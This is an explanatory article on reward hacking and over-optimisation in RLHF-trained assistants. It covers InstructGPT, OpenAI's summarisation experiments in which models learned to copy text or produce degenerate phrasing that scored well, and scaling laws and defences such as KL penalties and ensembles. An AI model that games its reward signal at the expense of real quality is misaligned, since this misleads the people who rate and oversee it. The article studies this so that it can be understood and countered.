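# Reward hacking and over-optimisation in assistants trained on human-rated responses

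## How assistants learn from rated responses

Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT train them partly on people's judgements of their answers. A person reads two or more answers to the same request and marks the best one, and training then makes answers like it more likely. These judgements are a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for quality, which nobody can measure directly. They carry real information, but some answers look better to the people judging them without being better, and training that optimises heavily for the judgements tends to produce more of those answers. Reward hacking means scoring highly in a way that does not serve the purpose of the score. Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where real quality begins to fall.

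An assistant starts as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). At that stage it continues text and has no particular tendency to follow instructions or answer questions well, so developers train it further to do both.

### The three steps of InstructGPT

The usual historical example is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used.

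OpenAI's researchers began with demonstrations, example answers for a model to imitate. About 40 contractors, hired after a screening test, wrote them for roughly 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the request that a user types). Some prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote others themselves. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusts the model to make each token of a demonstration more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This step treats every demonstration as correct, including its tics of style, and does not distinguish better answers from worse ones.

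For the second step the team used about 33,000 prompts and had models write several answers to each. The contractors, now acting as raters, ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Ranking is cheap compared with writing, and it yields a lot of data: an order over nine answers settles 36 pairwise comparisons. On these comparisons the team trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a prediction of how highly raters would rate the answer. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects the numbers to the choices. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

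P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater should prefer each one 50% of the time. A score difference of 1 means that a rater should prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Training sets the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the differences between scores matter. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

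The last step is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The model in training, known as the policy, started as a copy of the SFT model. It generated answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raised the probability of answers that scored well. The reward model replaced human raters in this step, which makes the method affordable but also exposes it to the reward model's mistakes. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

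Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time. Other raters, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

A developer can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. Best-of-n means drawing n answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling means generating many answers and fine-tuning the model on the high-scoring ones, as if they were demonstrations. Usage varies, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-n.

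### Why the SFT model keeps its influence

The reinforcement-learning step does not chase the score alone. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, specifically to limit over-optimisation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective in its standard form, which for a given prompt comes to

maximise: (average of r(y) over the policy's answers y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

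Here π is the policy and π_ref is a fixed reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over answers that the policy produces, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the reference model would seldom give. The number β sets the price of that movement. The problem has an exact solution:

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

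The ideal policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the score, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. PPO only approximates this policy, but the formula is a good guide to the goal of training.

In a hypothetical case, the reference model ends one answer in ten with a bulleted recap, and the reward model scores those answers one point higher than the rest. With β at 1, the recap appears in 23% of the ideal policy's answers. With β at 0.2, a much weaker penalty, it appears in 94%. If the reward model instead scored answers with and without the recap alike, the share would stay at 10% for any β, because the ideal policy keeps a habit of the reference model at the same rate when the habit neither raises nor lowers the reward.

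The supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model is usually both the reference model and the policy's starting point. Rafailov and colleagues add that the reward model often begins as a copy of it with a new output layer. Most of the answers that raters compared for InstructGPT also came from SFT models. Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown, so if every answer to a prompt shares a flaw, their ranking gives the reward model no evidence that it is a flaw.

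Training can also strengthen a habit that raters aren't directly rewarding, if it tends to occur alongside something they are. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe a starting model whose confident-sounding answers are also more often correct. Raters pick the correct answers, the reward model learns to favour confidence, and reinforcement learning then makes the assistant more confident. They are writing about habits from the original text training, but the mechanism would also apply to habits learned from demonstrations. They class the problem of inherited habits as tractable, meaning that better practice could address it without abandoning RLHF, and changing how demonstrations are chosen is one obvious thing to try.

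Newer methods still depend on the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the solution above so that a developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but the formula still includes the reference model. Where the original SFT model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues build a substitute by fine-tuning on the answers that raters preferred.

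In Ouyang and colleagues' work, the reward model, a proxy for human judgement, influenced the assistant before reinforcement learning started. They trained their supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models for 16 passes through the demonstrations, although the fit to held-out demonstrations got worse after the first pass. They did so because further passes improved reward-model scores and human ratings, and they chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score.

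### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The common version of this idea is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Over-optimisation is an example of this law in training. The proxy score rises throughout, while real quality rises for a time and then falls. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model earns higher proxy scores even on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect what people wanted.

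Reward hacking is a behaviour, while over-optimisation describes how a training run progresses, and either term can apply without the other. For example, a policy might earn extra reward by padding its answers from early in training while the answers still improve overall. That would be reward hacking in the everyday sense, but not yet over-optimisation.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across all possible policies that choose at random among actions, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance. This result applies less directly to a training run with a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to where it started. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes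 the weaker and more realistic assumption that the proxy correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting policy. Even then, optimising the proxy alone can break the correlation and produce a policy worse than the starting one.

### Rater error and reward-model error

Between an answer's score and its quality stands a third quantity, the approval that raters would give it. So the gap has two parts:

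score − quality = (approval − quality) + (score − approval)

The first bracket is rater error, the difference between what raters approve and what is good. The second is reward-model error, the difference between what the reward model scores highly and what raters would approve.

InstructGPT's hedging is a likely example of rater error. When asked a simple question, the model sometimes replied that there was no one answer and listed several, even when the context made one answer fairly clear. Ouyang and colleagues had instructed raters to reward humility about what one knows. They suspected that raters therefore tended to prefer hedged answers, and that the reward model learned this preference. They did not test this, but if they were right, the reward model reflected the raters' judgements accurately. As an example of reward-model error, Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens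 raters never asked for. These tokens happen to raise the score because of accidents in the reward model's training.

A more accurate reward model predicts raters' judgments more closely, but it doesn't correct errors in those judgments. If raters overvalue hedging, a perfect model of their judgments will overvalue it too. Better conditions help raters judge more accurately, but only up to a point. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

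Rater error is also harder to notice. As Casper and colleagues explain, developers usually evaluate a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to rate the results, so the test relies on the same human approval as the training. Neither step will reveal a mistake that raters make consistently. Catching it requires an outside standard, such as a known correct answer.

Raters do not always approve of the same responses. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward model learned a kind of average of their judgements.

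### Why strong optimisation favours rare answers

A reward model's error tends to be small on answers like those that raters compared, but nothing guarantees that it is small on other answers, and large errors can do harm. Casper and colleagues note that many different reward models can fit the same comparisons, even with unlimited data and correct labels. These models can disagree about answers that the data barely covers.

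Under the solution to the RLHF objective, a small β can turn a rare answer that the reward model overrates into the usual one. Suppose that the reference model gives some peculiar kind of answer once in a million times, and that the reward model overrates it by four points while scoring everything else at zero. With β at 1, the ideal policy gives the peculiar answer about once in 18,000 times, rarely enough to go unnoticed. With β at 0.2, it gives that answer 99.8% of the time. Raters would probably never have seen such an answer, because 33,000 prompts with at most nine answers each yield fewer than 300,000 answers. The exponential in the solution raises the probability of the highest-scoring answers, including kinds the reward model had no chance to learn about.

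Bell-curve noise in the scores would not be enough to make quality fall. Gao and colleagues work through a toy case in which the proxy score equals true quality plus an independent error, with both following a bell curve. If the two vary equally, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of real quality on average, so quality keeps rising. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the regressional form of Goodhart's law and contrasts it with an extremal form, in which optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. Gao and colleagues did observe quality falling, so something besides bell-curve noise must have been involved. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang attribute the difference to the tails of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. Pushing the measure too far is either useless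 for the goal or actively harmful to it, and harm is more likely when the tails are long.

Developers have two standard defences. The first is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near answers on which the reward model is accurate, although in the experiments of Gao and colleagues it had the same effect on quality as stopping training early. The second is to collect fresh ratings on the new policy's answers and retrain the reward model. The InstructGPT team drew some of its comparisons from policies that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Fresh ratings correct the reward model's errors on the kinds of answers the policy now gives, but they don't correct rater error because they come from the same sort of raters. The KL penalty limits the effect of both kinds of error, but it also limits improvement.

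### The sequence in 2026

Liu and colleagues still present SFT, reward modelling and policy optimisation as the standard sequence, and human ratings now sit beside other sources of reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey these. An AI judge, which is another language model, can do the comparing in place of a person, and developers may give it a written rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. For mathematics and programming, automatic checks such as unit tests can reward an answer that passes. (Both works review published research, so they show what methods are in use without revealing any one company's recipe.)

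Wang and colleagues regard all of these as imperfect proxies. An AI judge has its own blind spots and stylistic preferences, and a policy trained on its verdicts will drift towards them. Automatic checks of the final result are harder to game, but they are narrow. A lucky guess with invented reasoning can earn the same reward as a valid derivation, and a unit test can't measure whether an explanation is clear or a reply is too flattering. Training for qualities like those still depends on the judgement of a person or a model.

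## Summaries optimised for human judges, 2019–2020

Before InstructGPT, OpenAI tested the method on summaries, which are short and let a rater check them against the source text. This work produced two of the earliest measurements of the effects of optimising a language model for the approval of real people.

### A model that learned to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters, to summarise CNN and Daily Mail news articles and Reddit posts. Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Freelance raters, hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI, picked the best of four summaries of a text. The main models were trained using 60,000 of these choices.

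To learn from a choice among four, the reward model used an extended version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(summary b chosen) = exp(r_b) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4))

Four equal scores give each summary a 25% chance. A summary that scores one point above three equal rivals has a 48% chance.

The main policy went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without training on demonstrations. For comparison, the team trained one model only on human-written summaries and another on those summaries and then on ratings. They measured how many of each model's sentences were copied word for word from the source, and checked 30 summaries per model and dataset for claims the source did not support.

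| Training of GPT-2 | Sentences copied (Reddit / news) | Accurate summaries out of 30 (Reddit / news) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 |
| Human-written summaries | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 |
| Ratings | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 |
| Human-written summaries, then ratings | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 |

The model trained only on ratings had learned to copy from the text it was summarising. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they slightly preferred a baseline that just copies the first three sentences of the text, choosing it over the model's summary for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

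The trained model copied from different places depending on how the post began. Its summaries of Reddit posts started with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". Ziegler and colleagues did not credit the reward model for this, because GPT-2 also skipped greetings before this training.

The last row of the table helps show how demonstrations affected copying. Both models trained on ratings learned from 60,000 human choices, but the one that had first imitated human-written summaries copied far less, because that starting point kept it closer to paraphrase. Raters still preferred the other model's summaries on 80% of posts and 74% of articles.

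### Why a hurried rater would pick the copy

The instructions told raters that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own. They counted information absent from the text against a summary, and for news articles they also ruled out quotations that did not appear there verbatim. They did not mention copying.

Copying is safe under those rules because a sentence lifted whole from an article usually stays true, and a rater can verify it by finding it on the page. A paraphrase takes longer to check because the rater has to compare meanings, and GPT-2 paraphrased badly, often swapping names or merging sentences into something false. On each dataset, only 6 of the 30 untrained GPT-2 summaries that the researchers checked were accurate. A rater comparing four of its attempts could reasonably pick the one that repeated the source.

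In *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post published with the paper, OpenAI's researchers wrote that raters want to work as fast as possible, and can do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." They offered this as an explanation of the results and reported no separate test of it in the paper.

A preference for accuracy can't explain everything, because raters also preferred copied sentences to the human-written references. The researchers disagreed with them, and judged the references accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Their agreement rates suggest a wider mismatch. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two authors of the paper agreed 61% of the time, while an author and a rater agreed only 38% of the time, according to the table in the paper's appendix. Chance would give 25%. (The main text gives 46% for authors and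 raters, which is the table's figure for two raters.)

The reference summaries were an unreliable standard, though. One Reddit author had summed up a long, heartfelt post about a favourite singer as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A rater could reasonably prefer three sentences of the original post. OpenAI researchers found problems with the news references too when they returned to the question in 2020. Their new raters, whom they supervised much more closely, still preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. The researchers read the cases where the ratings differed most and concluded that the raters had good reason for their preference. The references came from the highlights that news sites print beside an article, and these often left out a key point that the headline had already given, or added facts that the article did not contain.

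The 96% and 84% figures overstate rater error, because raters who preferred copying were sometimes right to choose a dull but accurate extract over a poor reference summary. Stronger evidence of rater error comes from the low agreement between raters and researchers, and from the model trained on the raters' choices, which hardly summarised in its own words.

### Ratings collected during training

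Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting ratings during training so that the reward model would stay accurate as the policy moved away from the original GPT-2. They sent raters new summaries sampled from the current policy and retrained the reward model 19 times over the run. If ratings fell behind schedule, training paused until they arrived.

With the same number of ratings, collecting fresh ones during training worked better than training the reward model only on the original model's summaries. Raters preferred the policy trained with fresh ratings on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. Without fresh ratings, the Reddit model's summaries were often inaccurate. The authors warned that the gap on an automatic measure of summary quality might be largely noise, since results varied a lot between training runs and the team could not do many repeats. On two easier tasks, continuing a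 passage of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 ratings were enough and fresh ones made no difference.

OpenAI collected fresh ratings to keep the reward model accurate on new summaries. It reported that this method needed answers from raters quickly, typically within about 30 minutes. That left little time to check their work and made it harder to notice what they were rewarding. By the time Scale AI identified a careless rater, some of that person's choices might already have gone into the reward model, and the researchers often discovered a drop in data quality only after a run had finished. They blamed this arrangement for their failure to catch the copying.

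### Slower ratings and closer supervision

The researchers planned to switch to collecting ratings in batches. They would collect a large set, check it, train on it with the reward model held fixed, then sample new summaries and repeat. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, with larger models and a filtered set of Reddit posts.

The researchers also rewrote the task for raters. The new instructions described a good summary as a shorter text that serves the same purpose as the original and conveys the same information. They listed the qualities to look for, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Raters now compared two summaries at a time and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. Before reading the original post, they wrote down what they took each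 summary to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss, and made it harder to judge a summary just by spotting copied text.

The researchers trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. They sent some comparisons to many raters to find and discuss disagreements. The researchers also did some of the rating themselves and tracked how often the raters agreed with them.

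In 2020, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because chance agreement was 25% then and 50% in 2020, when there were only two options. But in 2019 raters had agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other. The change shows that raters were now applying roughly the standard the researchers had in mind, although it doesn't prove that their judgements were right, since both groups could have missed the same problems.

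Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model optimised for human preferences to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, 43% of the time.

### Predicted and actual preference

Stiennon and colleagues then asked how far they could optimise against the reward model before it stopped being useful. Ziegler and colleagues had already seen this kind of optimisation fail in a 2019 side experiment, in which they replaced the human raters with a program that scores how positive a text sounds and removed the KL penalty. The policy learned to continue every passage of fiction with strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the program rated 99.97% likely to be positive. That output was obviously nonsense, but a reward model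 trained on careful human comparisons might fail more gradually, which would make the failure harder to detect.

The 2020 experiment used an early version of the reward model and kept it fixed. The team trained a series of policies against it, each with a different KL penalty, and recorded three things for each policy:

- its KL divergence from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model;
- how often, according to the reward model, raters would prefer its summaries to the references;
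- how often raters did prefer them.

With light optimisation, the predicted and actual preference rates rose together. With further optimisation, the predicted rate kept rising while the actual rate levelled off and then fell. At the strongest optimisation tested, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. This was the first over-optimisation curve for a language model that researchers had measured with human raters, and later work fitted formulas to such curves.

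The appendix includes summaries from an over-optimised policy. One, for a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" It continues in this breathless style, with misspellings and a crude plea for help that hardly fits the post. Summaries of unrelated posts repeat some of its odd phrases. The researchers described these samples as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but noted that they still gave the rough gist of the post.

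The scorer in the 2019 side experiment measured only positive tone, so no other quality survived. The 2020 reward model had learned something real about whether a summary covers its source, and even the over-optimised policy still had to score well on coverage. But the model had not learned that no rater would accept such language. Stiennon and colleagues pointed to its limited capacity and to its training data, a fairly small set of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. Presumably few or none of those summaries used such language, so the raters had little or no chance to reject it.

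A developer who relied only on the reward model's score would have released one of the worst policies. Finding the best one required human ratings of policies at several distances from the SFT model. Switching to a standard automatic measure would not have helped. When Stiennon and colleagues ran a similar test with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with the reward model.

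### Which error each experiment exposed

The 2019 model that copied text into its summaries mainly shows rater error. Its reward model accurately predicted what raters wanted, as they confirmed by repeatedly choosing the copied summaries. The appropriate remedy was clearer instructions and closer supervision.

The over-optimised summaries of 2020 show reward-model error. The same kind of rater who had supplied the training comparisons disliked them, so the reward model had mis-scored text unlike anything in those comparisons. Better instructions for raters would not have fixed this, but stopping optimisation earlier would have, and collecting comparisons of the new summaries might have.

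The 2020 curve cannot show rater error, such as too strong a preference for longer summaries, because both of its lines are based on raters' approval. For the same reason, the same graph for the copying model might have made that model look successful.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the 2020 method from OpenAI's published data, using openly available models of three sizes and four training runs for each. They confirmed that the method works and that its results improve with scale. Larger reward models predicted human choices more accurately, and larger policies beat the reference summaries more often. Because GPT-3.5, another language model, judged the summary comparisons, the result is weak evidence of how people would rate the summaries. It also doesn't verify the point at which human preference began to fall in the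 2020 study.

Huang and colleagues' reward models offer some support for OpenAI's account of why the scores failed. The training comparisons came from 47 pairings of summary sources, such as two particular models, while the test comparisons came from 241. The reward models were less accurate on the test comparisons, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the unfamiliar material.

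## Measuring over-optimisation against a simulated judge

Each point on the 2020 summarisation curve needed a fresh batch of human comparisons. Fitting a formula requires many more points, as well as repeated runs with reward models of different sizes. Measuring small differences in preference also takes many ratings. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by using a reward model in place of human raters.

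### The gold model and its proxies

They took the reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold model. The experiment then ran through the usual steps:

1. A policy, fine-tuned on the InstructGPT demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, and they held back 10% for testing.
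3. On the other 90,000 they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n or by PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

The training data for each proxy recorded which answer won but not the margin. Most policies had 1.2 billion parameters and a few had 6 billion. The team shifted and scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero and one unit was one standard deviation.

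The appendix gives an example using a 12-million-parameter proxy and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, it was a remark about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on single prompts vary irregularly like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

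### Two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Both depend on the proxy and on the method of optimisation. (The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

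For best-of-n nobody has to estimate the KL divergence, because it follows from n. Take an answer that outscores a share u of everything the model might write. Best-of-n returns it only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so its probability changes by a factor of n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the answers that best-of-n returns gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Ties between answers make the true figure somewhat lower. Since KL grows with the logarithm of n, each further step gets expensive.

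With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to a KL of 4 and an n of about 147.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

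Ten draws give most of the benefit. Beyond 147 draws, further selection lowers the gold score, slowly at first. At 24 million draws, the chosen answer is no better than a random one. The proxy score would keep rising across every row of the table.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted a formula to the early part of each curve and checked its predictions against the rest. This is weaker evidence, because they had already seen the whole curves when they chose that formula.

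Under the reinforcement-learning formula, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1). The same invented coefficients give a d of about 20 and a KL of about 400. This comparison is rough because real coefficients differ between the two methods, but reinforcement learning did use far more KL in the experiments. Best-of-n only picks among answers that the starting model already gives, while each PPO update builds on the previous one, so KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

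### What moved the peak

Larger proxies did better: β shrank smoothly as their parameter count grew, roughly with the logarithm of the count, and α hardly changed under reinforcement learning. In the invented example, halving β would double the peak gold score and move the peak from d = 2 to d = 4. Gao and colleagues interpret β mostly as the gold score lost when answers leave the range the proxy was trained on, so on their account larger proxies are more robust outside that range.

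More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons helped, but four passes through the same 2,000 did not. The team found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best attainable gold score grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion, and they vary M from 600 to 300,000. The reasoning starts from the fact that the best of m random draws from a bell curve beats the average by about √(2 ln m) standard deviations. Because M comparisons can cover only a limited number of answers, they can support only a limited amount of selection. Going from 3,000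 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about a quarter.

Aouad and colleagues' theory also implies that developers should stop optimising at a KL budget that grows with log M. Optimising further relies on distinctions that the data never contained. The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), while growth in proportion to M or √M fitted badly. They tested the law with best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning, but have not yet tested it with human ratings or a trained policy.

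The larger policy was no better at exploiting the proxy's errors, at least in a comparison of only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It let the policy earn a higher proxy score at a given KL but produced no measurable gain in gold score, so the gap between the two widened. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and they left the penalty out of their other runs.

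They also used their formula to estimate how much retraining the reward model during training would help. If a developer splits the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the formula predicts an extra gold score of β·d·ln k. They assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round and that distances add up, but did not test either assumption with repeated rounds.

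### A judge without rater error

This design sets rater error to zero, because whatever the gold model scores highly counts as good. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Selecting answers by human scores alone, with no reward model, would leave rater error as the only problem.

The riddle shows how far the gold model can be from the truth. It scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", which is correct.

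The simulation also made the proxies' task easier than real training would, because its labels never contradicted the gold scores, whereas human raters often disagree with each other. Later teams found the same rise and fall with other models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduces it under PPO with openly available models, using a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be specific to OpenAI's models, though the judge was still a model rather than a group of human raters.

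### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust answers they disagree on. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed. They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

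Suppose that four of the five models give an answer 1 point and the fifth, by mistake, gives it 6. The mean is 2, which beats a rival answer to which all five give 1.5. The rival wins under the other two rules, because the first answer's minimum is 1 and its mean minus half its variance of 4 is 0. Taking the minimum protects the policy as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer.

Their setup followed Gao and colleagues', with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, but they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. Under best-of-n, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation. The plain mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed it. A single reward model needed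 a weight of 0.2, which considerably reduced quality.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human comparisons to test how much the members of an ensemble differ, and their results were less encouraging. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, with different random seeds, and fine-tuned each of them five times into a reward model. All 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. But when two reward models with different pretraining were each used to pick the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reward models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same answers.

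So an ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning, like the one Coste and colleagues used, is less varied than it looks. Ensembles with separate pretraining did better. On summaries chosen by best-of-n, ensembles of the largest reward models had a win rate against the SFT model of 90% with separate pretraining and 87.3% with shared pretraining, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. But separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, and it did not solve the problem. In an assistant trained for helpfulness, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

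I think the two results are compatible, or nearly so. Coste and colleagues added random label errors, whose effect on a reward model depends partly on chance, so five models can offset each other's errors. But a mild preference for lists in the human data is common to all five, and they extrapolate from it in the same direction. For the same reason, an ensemble will not remove rater error.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that an evaluator can share the errors of the reward model it is meant to check. They evaluated policies with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, and again with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those comparisons. The PaLM 2 evaluation revealed more reward hacking.

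### KL penalties and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error's size grows.

In a hypothetical case, the starting model gives a certain worthless answer once in 100 million times, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. A policy that gives this answer once in 1,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before, gains 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence is only about 0.01, because 999 answers in 1,000 come from the old distribution. With a heavy enough tail, there is always a rarer and more overrated answer, so a policy's average reward can rise without limit while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero and its real quality stays the same.

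When errors are light-tailed, the KL penalty for making extreme answers common outgrows the reward. Under a bell curve, for example, an answer x standard deviations out has a probability of roughly e^(−x²/2), so the penalty grows with x² while the reward grows only with x. Kwa and colleagues show that if light-tailed errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes quality rise without bound.

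To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token strings that one of the models, Starling 7B, would overrate. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the score by only about 0.02 points. For those models, these results are fairly reassuring about the extreme failure. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

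### Direct preference methods

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They used seven settings of the KL weight and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the reference summaries.

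Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose constraints, most runs performed best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model was affected most, and IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other two methods. The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support the rise and fall in win rates more than any particular formula for it.

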